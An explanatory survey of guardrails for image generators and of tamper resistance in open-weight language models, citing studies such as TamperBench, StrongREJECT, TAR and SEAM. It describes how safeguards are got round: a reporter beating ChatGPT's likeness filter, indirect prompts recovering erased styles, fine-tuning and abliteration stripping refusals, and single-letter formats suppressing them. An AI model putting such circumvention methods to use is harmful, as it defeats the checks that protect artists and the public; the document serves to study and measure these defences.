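Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that came out in August 2022. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, and layers called cross-attention feed these into the part of the model that predicts the noise. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

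$$
\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\big]
$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the prompt affects the prediction. Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the model predicts noise of 0.30 without a prompt and 0.50 when the prompt names Van Gogh. With $\alpha = 7.5$, a common value, the program uses $0.30 + 7.5 \times (0.50 - 0.30) = 1.80$. Thousands of these adjustments over many steps produce a swirling sky like Van Gogh's.

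The cross-attention layers hold only part of what the model has learned about a subject. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. The cross-attention layers helped draw the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while other layers helped whether or not it did. Other words can therefore still activate the learned features after a name is blocked.

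### Refusing names

Refusing to imitate named artists does not change the model. When OpenAI launched a new image tool in ChatGPT in March 2025, it said the tool would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but it allowed the broader styles of studios. Within days, users were turning their photographs into scenes from Studio Ghibli films. The climbing magazine Gripped said the tool had gone viral for this and for its imitations of Disney and Pixar.

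Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, is alive, so OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists applied to prompts that named him. The rule did little to protect the look he is known for, because naming the studio produces much the same features. OpenAI had chosen to permit studio styles, so the guardrail was working as intended.

A rule about living artists also leaves out those who died recently. Gandikota and colleagues studied imitations of several contemporary artists, including Kelly McKernan, who is alive and would be covered, and Thomas Kinkade, who died in 2012 and would not. The rule hinders people with good reasons to use a name, such as an illustrator who wants variations on her own drawings.

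Rules about people's likenesses have the same weakness. In GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, one reporter got past ChatGPT's safeguard in a handful of attempts and got a realistic picture of Donald Trump. This shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often it did.

### Rewriting requests

A service can have a language model rewrite a prompt before the image generator receives it, instead of refusing the request. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) reproduces a template for doing this with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator. The template covers artists and studios whose latest work dates from after 1912, so it would have applied to Studio Ghibli. The language model has to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. It must also change a copyrighted character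 into a specific different one, for example one with another hair style or colour.

The user still gets a picture, which is an advantage over a refusal. But three well-chosen adjectives, a movement and a medium together describe the style, and that may be enough to reproduce it. The same paper lists keywords and descriptions that make models draw Nintendo's Mario even when the prompt doesn't name him. A rewriter that checks for names will miss these, and the user may not have had Mario in mind.

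Rewriting also overrides harmless requests. The template applies even when the user asks for the prompt to stay unchanged, and its cut-off date is early enough to include Picasso and Matisse as well as artists who are still working. A teacher who asks for a picture in Picasso's style to explain Cubism gets a generic Cubist picture instead.

### Checking the finished image

A checker examines the generated image, so it can detect a character regardless of the prompt. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a checker that screened for explicit images but not for styles. Users could leave it out, as they can with any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and Gandikota and colleagues cite instructions for doing so from the month of the release.

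An artist's style is hard to check for. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and works by a different artist with a similar style 3.16. A checker strict enough to block the imitations would also block many pictures in the style of similar human artists.

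Characters have more definite features than styles, but a checker that looks for them can still block many harmless pictures. Suppose that one in 1,000 generated pictures shows a protected character, and that a checker catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of all other pictures. In a million pictures, it would block 950 of the 1,000 that show protected characters, along with 9,990 harmless ones. It also can't distinguish a parody or a licensed use from an infringement, because the difference lies outside the picture.

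Complaints from autumn 2026 suggest that image generators still produce recognisable material. Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, saw AI-generated pictures of the monster in Silicon Valley and at Oktoberfest, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*. The pictures show that some tool could draw the character, but not how many attempts it took or whether the tool had a guardrail against it.

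May (2026), in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, reports that ChatGPT had been signing imitation New Yorker cartoons with real cartoonists' names. One cartoon, about Dolly Parton and Tim Curry, was signed "BLOPER", Brendan Loper's signature. Unless the user had supplied one of Loper's cartoons, the model must have learned the signature from his published work. A signature is a specific mark that a checker could look for, unlike a drawing's style.

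Examples like these reach the press because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often guardrails fail. A few refusals are even weaker evidence, because a guardrail that fails 45% of the time would still refuse five requests in a row about once in 20 tries.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

All the restrictions so far work around the image generator. Concept erasure retrains the generator itself so that it stops drawing a particular style, character or object. The method of Gandikota and colleagues needs only the concept's name, because the original model supplies everything else. Its aim is

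$$
P_{\text{new}}(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}
$$

where $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the probability that the old model produces picture $x$, $P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)$ is how strongly it associates that picture with the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Take two pictures that were equally likely before, one associated with Van Gogh at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, the first becomes 90 times less likely than the second. As with preference training in language models, this reweights what the model can produce and rules nothing out.

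In terms of predicted noise, the goal becomes

$$
\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t)\big]
$$

Training adjusts the new model until its prediction for the prompt $c$ matches the right-hand side. In the earlier example, the target is $0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10$. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.30, exaggerating the difference now gives −1.20 instead of 1.80. Including the name in the prompt now shifts the picture away from the style as strongly as it used to shift it towards the style. Training applies this target only to prompts that name the concept.

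To remove an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues retrained only the cross-attention layers. Van Gogh's style then disappeared when the prompt named him, with little effect on other artists, but most of the features the model had learned remained. Retraining the other layers instead removed the style more widely, but it also removed features of Van Gogh's painting from pictures in other artists' styles.

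The first version worked very well by the usual test. When the prompt named an erased artist, the 13 raters gave its pictures an average score of 1.12, down from 3.21. Two methods that steer the model during generation, without changing its weights, scored 2.00 and 2.22.

Erasing whole objects caused more damage. Averaged over ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, and the other nine objects in 63.2%, also down from 78.2%. Erasing the French horn almost eliminated it but reduced recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of cases. In a test with another concept, raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%.

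### What later tests recovered

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that nobody could get around their erasure method, even with access to the weights. Later the same year, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) recovered erased styles from models treated with seven methods, including Gandikota's, without changing any weights (*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*). Raters judged the recovered pictures closer to the artists' styles than pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion.

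Such a test could teach the model a style instead of finding one it already had. Pham and colleagues checked this by trying to draw out concepts that were rare or absent in a model's training data. In one experiment, they trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. Recovery worked much worse for the missing concepts, so the erased models had probably retained most of what was recovered from them.

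In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that avoids a concept and one that has lost it. They erased ten objects and three art styles with several methods, then tested for the concepts in different ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the concept. For the third column, the original model ran the first ten of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased ran the rest.

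| Method | Concept named in the prompt | After an automated search for inputs | Finishing a picture begun by the untouched model | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, a direct edit of the cross-attention weights | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| Gandikota and colleagues, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
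| STEREO, trained against searches for the concept | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Training directly against the concept | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

When the prompt named the concept, all five methods looked successful, with rates below 5%. Their results differed widely on the harder tests. The methods that held up best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the models then drew correctly in only about half of cases. This gives a developer who needs a useful model a reason to choose a weaker method.

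The test with partly generated pictures may overstate how much a model still knows, because the rough shape of an object may already be in place after ten steps, and finishing it takes less knowledge than drawing it from nothing. But the last method in the table rarely led to a finished object from the same starting point, so the shape alone does not explain the high rates in the first two rows.

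Users can sometimes recover an erased concept with an ordinary prompt instead of a technical search. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including 40 art styles and 30 company logos. Most methods were noticeably worse at suppressing a concept when the prompt described it without naming it. A description of Van Gogh's subjects and brushwork brought back his style, and a description of the shoe brought back the Converse logo.

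In the same tests, erasing a concept also made the models worse for harmless uses. Most methods did more damage to concepts that looked like the erased one than to randomly chosen ones, and the edited models took two to eight times as long as the original to draw a picture. To varying degrees, they also drew more men and more white people than the original did when the prompt didn't specify gender or race.

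Similar styles are especially hard to separate. *SHIFT* (2026) tries to remove styles from the newer generator Flux.1 by altering its internal activity. It describes artists as densely packed in the space where the model represents prompts, so it doesn't intervene on prompts that are only loosely related to the target style. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) notes that erasure can suppress concepts related to the target in meaning or appearance. Protecting one illustrator's style can therefore make the model worse at a whole genre.

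Ordinary customisation can also weaken an erasure, much as harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in language models. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned erased models on four photographs of a dog. In models erased with the method of Gandikota and colleagues, Van Gogh's style then appeared in 6% to 10% of the pictures meant to show it, up from 2%. The rate for guns, another erased concept, rose from 2% to between 6% and 24%, depending on the type of fine-tuning. The Van Gogh figures are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so the rise may amount to only two to four pictures. The largest increase for guns is harder to attribute to chance.

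Li and colleagues tried to stop fine-tuning from undoing the erasure by keeping it out of 30 attention heads, small units of the model that fine-tuning tends to leave unchanged. When they used their own method without this protection, guns reappeared in 34% of pictures after fine-tuning, compared with 6% with it. Their explanation is that later training pulls these heads back towards their original behaviour, which undoes any erasure stored there.

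The evidence for that is mixed. Protecting 30 random heads held the figure to 4%, so the choice of heads hardly mattered for plain requests. It did matter for hostile prompts, which succeeded 42% of the time with the random heads and 16% with the stable ones. Li and colleagues also say their method offers no guarantee against someone who retrains the model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

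Van Gogh is a convenient test case, but his paintings are widespread online, so a model may learn his style more deeply than a little-known illustrator's. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a less deeply learned style would be harder to recover. The illustrator's style could also be harder to notice, because a classifier needs many examples of a style to recognise it.

### Leaving works out of the training data

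Leaving works out of the training data is the most thorough of these restrictions, because a model that never learned a style has nothing to recover. It is also the most expensive, since the developer has to train the model again. Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022. According to Gandikota and colleagues, the training took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Version 2.0 still produced explicit images, about half as often as version 1.4, and users complained that picture quality had declined.

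Many users also noticed that artists' names no longer worked as well. Stability AI said it had not removed artists' work from the training data. Version 2 had a different text encoder, trained on different data from the old one, and the new one apparently linked the names less closely to the styles. Users mistook this weaker link for missing knowledge, which is easy to do when the only test is to type a name.

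Leaving one artist out of the training data is hard because pictures by that artist may appear on thousands of websites without a useful caption, and imitations by fans carry much of the same information. Artists can also make small changes to their pictures before posting them so that a model learns the wrong style. As Gandikota and colleagues point out, this cannot remove a style from a model that has already learned it.

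Leaving a style or character out of the training data also doesn't keep it out once people have the weights. Four photographs were enough to teach the models one particular dog in Li and colleagues' experiment, and people use the same kinds of fine-tuning to add styles. How much harmless ability the model loses depends on how much the developer leaves out. A model trained without any recent art would learn little about how contemporary illustration looks, including features that no artist owns.

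### Disney and Universal against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which runs a hosted image generator, in a federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their complaint included pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters that the service had produced for users. Midjourney already blocked some content, such as violent images, and the studios argued that it could have blocked their characters by similar means. They said they had asked it to do so before suing, without success.

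Midjourney answered in August 2025 that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use. It also said that its terms of service forbid copyright infringement, and that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including fan art and social commentary.

The studios' argument is strong for prompts that name a character. A hosted service can easily refuse a prompt that names Darth Vader, and a company that already screens prompts can hardly call this impractical. The argument is weaker beyond names. Midjourney's filters showed that it could block a category of pictures, but not that it could recognise thousands of characters from indirect descriptions without also blocking parodies and original designs. A court could reasonably expect Midjourney to refuse prompts that name characters, but not to recognise indirect descriptions that reliably.

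## Measuring how much tampering a downloadable model withstands

Unlike Midjourney, the publisher of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that people use, so it needs to know before release how easily users could undo the guardrails. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity, on purpose or by accident, in a way that weakens its guardrails. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to weaken the guardrails while keeping the model useful.

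In a sound test, the tester first specifies who is altering the model and with what resources, then measures how often the model complies with harmful requests before and after the alteration. The tester also checks that the altered model is still competent, because scrambling a model's weights stops it from refusing but leaves it writing gibberish. Finally, the tester tries many variations of the alteration to find the worst case and reports how much effort that case took.

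### Who alters the model

Some people weaken a model's refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning, and others remove them on purpose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cover both cases in *TamperBench*, a study that comes with testing software. For deliberate removal, they assume a person who has full access to the weights and can choose among many methods.

Resources are harder to specify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that altering and running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. These requirements may not be very high, though. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) retrained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion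 weights, on a single server with eight processors.

The tester also has to decide which kinds of tampering to include, because a model that withstands one kind may fail against another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises the usual focus on fine-tuning, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources and without changing the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its guardrails.

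### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to measure compliance is to count the answers that contain no refusal phrase, but this greatly overstates the harm. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier claim that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The answers they got were mostly vague or incoherent.

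Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model judge each answer in three ways and combines the judgments into a score from 0 to 1:

$$
\text{score} = (1 - r)\times\frac{s + c}{2}
$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, $s$ measures how specific the answer is, and $c$ measures how convincing it is. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the program rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers a harmful request and the judge rates the answer 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. Then $s$ is 0.75, $c$ is 0.5, and the score is 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

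A model's overall score is the average over a set of requests, so a score of 0.5 could mean excellent answers to half of the requests or mediocre answers to all of them. The original set has 313 requests in six categories, including illegal goods and disinformation.

Souly and colleagues checked the scores against five people's ratings of 1,361 answers. Scoring answers by whether they lacked refusal phrases gave results that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's scores were 0.01 higher. StrongREJECT's typical error for a single answer was 0.08, but it rose to 0.20 for answers that people considered at least partly harmful. Tampered models produce mostly such answers, so StrongREJECT is less accurate in tamper tests than its overall error suggests.

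The judge's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, also require the higher rating when the judge is in doubt. Changing the judge can change the score considerably, so scores from different judges are not comparable. When Hossain and colleagues scored tampered versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.85 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge and 0.76 with a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scores.

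### Keeping only the competent versions

Hossain and colleagues tried 40 variations for most combinations of a model and a kind of tampering. They scored every altered model with StrongREJECT and with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They discarded those that had lost more than 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

Qwen3-8B's results show why the limit is necessary. The original model answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so an altered version had to score at least 53% to count. When the team ignored the limit and picked the most compliant version, that version scored 18%. Most questions have ten possible answers, so guessing would give about 10%. A model this damaged may comply with a request to explain a dangerous procedure, but its explanation is unlikely to be very useful.

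The 10% limit is a matter of judgment, and allowing a 20% loss raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. The check is also imprecise because it used only 560 questions. With that many questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, while the limit allows a drop of about six. The reported result is probably slightly too high because it is the best of up to 40 noisy scores.

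A model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, is a reasonable stand-in for several other skills. When a model lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro, it lost at least as much in following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the skill. Scores on a test of biology research skills did not rise and fall with MMLU-Pro scores, so a tester who worries about biological weapons should test biology directly.

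### Results on ordinary models

The main experiment tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two kinds used harmless training text, six used harmful examples, and one changed what happens inside the model while it runs. Every model, including five versions with added defences, scored above 0.74 in its worst case. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

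The six kinds of harmful training had similar effects, with scores between 0.76 and 0.84 when averaged over all the models. Changing the model's internal activity had milder effects on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models. But each such run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run, so the team used one fixed setup instead of searching for the best one. A search might have found a more damaging setup.

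Larger models were no more resistant to tampering in early tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion weights and 0.81 at 8 billion. After another kind of harmful training, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.88 and 0.89. Because these tests used only two large models and fewer variations, they show that the large models are vulnerable but not how vulnerability changes with size.

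The smallest models seemed to resist tampering better mainly because they were worse at answering. Across the malicious kinds of tampering, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version of Qwen3-8B, but the two refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. If the small model's answers had been as specific and convincing as the large one's, it would have scored about 0.83.

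The same problem affects scores from before tampering. Hossain and colleagues read ten outputs from the untampered base version of their smallest Llama model and found that nine continued the user's request instead of answering it. The model's low score is therefore weak evidence of guardrails. Testers comparing models should look at refusals and answer quality separately.

Doing so also helps explain why training a model to converse had opposite effects in two families. The finished version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, against 0.84 for its base version, because it refused more often and gave worse answers. Finished Llama models scored slightly higher than their base versions at 3 and 8 billion weights, and clearly higher at 1 billion. At 8 billion, both versions refused 10% of the requests, and the finished one gave slightly better answers. The tampering had removed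 most of the finished version's refusals but not its training in following instructions.

### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. After training on ordinary text from books, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. Each score in the 0.35 average came from the most harmful of 40 variations that passed the knowledge check, so a company that fine-tunes a model once, with sensible settings, would probably do less damage.

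Dombrowski and colleagues found larger effects when the training data consisted of requests paired with safe answers. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost none of 283 dangerous questions about biological weapons. After training on 50 harmless examples, it complied with 74%, about the same as the 73% after training on 51 harmful ones. In most of the other Llama sizes, the harmless examples weakened refusals less than the harmful ones did. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found the same for training on school mathematics.

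The 74% is surprising because many of the requests in this safe data were harmful, and the example answers refused them. So including some refusals in a fine-tuning set does not guarantee that a model keeps refusing, though the experiment does not show why. A company in this position might publish its model or offer it as a service without knowing that the refusals are weaker, which would give malicious users an unguarded model they did not have to make themselves.

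### The safety gap

A score for compliance treats a knowledgeable model and an ignorant one much the same if both write convincingly. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply compliance by knowledge:

$$
E = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{unguarded}} - E_{\text{guarded}}
$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous questions the model answers. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. Their product, $E$, estimates how much dangerous help the model can give. The gap is how much of that help the guardrails were blocking.

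The table shows the results for biology, with the products calculated from the published percentages. "Unguarded" means fine-tuned on the 51 harmful examples. The last three columns are rounded separately.

| Model | Accuracy before tampering | Compliance, guarded | Compliance, unguarded | $E$, guarded | $E$, unguarded | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
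| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Removing the guardrails barely changed accuracy, which is further evidence that safety training had left the knowledge in place. $E$ stayed close to zero at every size in most of the guarded Llama models but doubled in the unguarded ones. In both families, the gap between guarded and unguarded models was much wider for the largest model than for the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that tests of guarded models become more misleading as models grow.

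However, the increase has different causes in the two families. Larger Llama models had more knowledge and complied more once their guardrails were removed. Between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the product without guardrails hardly rose, and the gap widened mostly because the larger model's guardrails had been more effective before removal.

A small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer. Llama-3.1-70B, an older version of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, had a gap of only 0.34, compared with 0.49 for Llama-3.3-70B, although the two were about equally dangerous without guardrails. The older model's gap was smaller because its guardrails were weaker to begin with; it complied with 39% of the dangerous questions before any tampering. The unguarded product is more informative than the gap for deciding whether to release a model.

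The result also depends on how the tester removes the guardrails. When Dombrowski and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B (abliteration) instead of fine-tuning it, compliance rose to 98% and the gap rose to 0.73. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the quality score for written answers was 0.93 for the original model, 0.92 for the abliterated model and 0.70 for the fine-tuned model. All three models scored about the same on WMDP, so multiple-choice accuracy did not reflect the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's writing.

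### What the scores leave out

WMDP has four choices per question, so random guessing gets about 25% right. A model that guessed and complied with every request would therefore have a product of accuracy and compliance rate of about 0.25 without having any relevant knowledge. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that a model is as good at the dangerous questions as at the test questions, most of which are harmless in themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product may overstate the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous questions.

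StrongREJECT has a related weakness, because its judge rates whether an answer is convincing, and a convincing answer can be wrong. Fluent instructions with one incorrect quantity could score 1.0 and be useless or dangerous to the person who follows them. Experts would have to check the answers, or someone would have to test them in practice, to find such errors. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no set of realistic requests with expert answers for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

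A high score also doesn't mean that a model adds much to what people can find elsewhere. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. In *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the University of Waterloo raised the concern that tampered models could produce step-by-step instructions for making hazardous chemicals. TamperBench shows that the models stop refusing such requests. Researchers need harder tasks and a comparison group without the model to find out whether the answers would help someone who could not otherwise succeed.

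Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem, because the format can prevent refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B all 3,668 WMDP questions, both with and without the four answer choices. Without the choices, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. With the choices, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most attempts without them. Llama also got the questions it had mostly refused right about as often as the others.

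The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, adding this instruction cut the probability that its reply would start like a refusal from about 50% to 5%. Telling it only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 34% and 52%. When the researchers disabled the parts of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random parts had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing in Llama, but the same intervention did not bring refusals back in Qwen.

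A model's WMDP score is therefore evidence of what it knows but almost no evidence of what it would refuse to explain, so a developer who reported only that score would leave the guardrail untested. Dombrowski and colleagues use the test correctly. They count the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so that refusals cannot lower the accuracy, and they measure compliance separately with open-ended questions.

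### How much effort tampering takes

Two models can end up equally compliant after very different amounts of training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure models every 100 steps during a harmful fine-tuning run of 500 steps. Their score is in effect an average over the run:

$$
R = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t)\times\text{capability}(t)\,dt
$$

where $T$ is the length of the run and $t$ the current step. Suppose that two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and that safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when their protection fails. If this happens after 400 of 500 steps, $R$ is 0.37. If it happens after 50, $R$ is 0.20. A test that looked only at the beginning and end of the run would rate the two models as equal.

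The idea is sound, but this study measures safety as the share of WMDP biology questions that a model gets wrong. That measure suits models whose developers have removed their knowledge of the subject, but most of the 11 models tested had no such protection. Their scores therefore partly reflect how much biology they had learned, and hardly reflect their refusals. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and Qwen3-1.7B (0.334) scored higher than the larger Qwen3-4B (0.284). Each test had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

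Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the effort that tampering takes. Casper and colleagues mention training steps, the amount of text, computing power and human work as measures, and these can give very different impressions. Thousands of training steps, for example, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands them may be less secure than it sounds. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, though nobody knows how much it slows people down. Few developers of leading open-weight models report any tampering tests of their own.

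TamperBench does not report what its attacks cost, but its results give a rough idea of how much searching an attacker needs to do. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the average score across the malicious kinds of tampering was 0.82 to 0.85, only slightly below the worst case of 0.86 to 0.90. An attacker could therefore pick one of these methods almost at random and lose little, although most of the methods' scores already came from the best of many variations.

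Only one person has to remove a model's guardrails because, as Tse and colleagues point out, people can share the altered model, and anyone who downloads it gets a version without working guardrails. A cost of a few hundred dollars might deter a curious individual, but it offers little protection once someone else has paid it and shared the result.

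## Training refusals to survive tampering

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot stop people from altering the weights, but it can try to release weights from which refusals are hard to remove. Someone who tampers with a model on purpose usually wants it to comply with harmful requests and remain competent, so a defence can try to keep the refusals in place or make the model lose its competence if they are removed. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 recent defences by these two aims, which they call anchoring and self-destruction. Either way, the developer has to finish the defence before release, while an attacker can study the published weights and keep trying.

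### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is a prominent example of anchoring. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has a guardrail. They repeatedly simulate an attack on it and adjust the weights so that the guardrail would still work afterwards. The training objective is

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
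$$

$a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a set $A$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after that attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is small when the attacked model still behaves safely. For refusals, it is the DPO loss, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is small when the model, before any attack, predicts ordinary text well and keeps its activations close to their original values. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between safety after an attack and usefulness before one.

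In each round, the training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps to simulate an attack. It works out which small change to the copy's weights would reduce $L_{\text{TR}}$ and applies that change to the original weights. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, and the copy would refuse more readily if that weight were slightly higher. The program might raise the original weight to 2.1, assuming the next attack will again lower it by 0.6, to 1.5. This shortcut saves a lot of computing but is only approximate, because an attack that starts from different weights changes them by different amounts.

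The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to keep the attacker's loss high, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. To keep a model from outputting dangerous knowledge, they had more success rewarding the attacked model for spreading its probability over many possible next words.

TAR made refusals only slightly more durable. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, hostile requests succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% of the time against the TAR version. The TAR version was also worse at conversation before any tampering, scoring 6.3 out of 10 on a standard test, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

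The results for withholding knowledge were much better. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the TAR version 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across 26 kinds of tampering, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods climbed back to between 61% and 66%. But the TAR version's accuracy on unrelated subjects was 54.7%, down from 67.3%, which is a large loss for a model that is supposed to be useful.

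### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM, short for self-destructive language model, lets an attacker train the model but tries to ensure that harmful training ruins it. The method depends on gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for useful ones. In slightly simplified notation, their loss is

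$$
L(\theta) = -\log L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \;+\; \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_u}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_u\rVert}
$$

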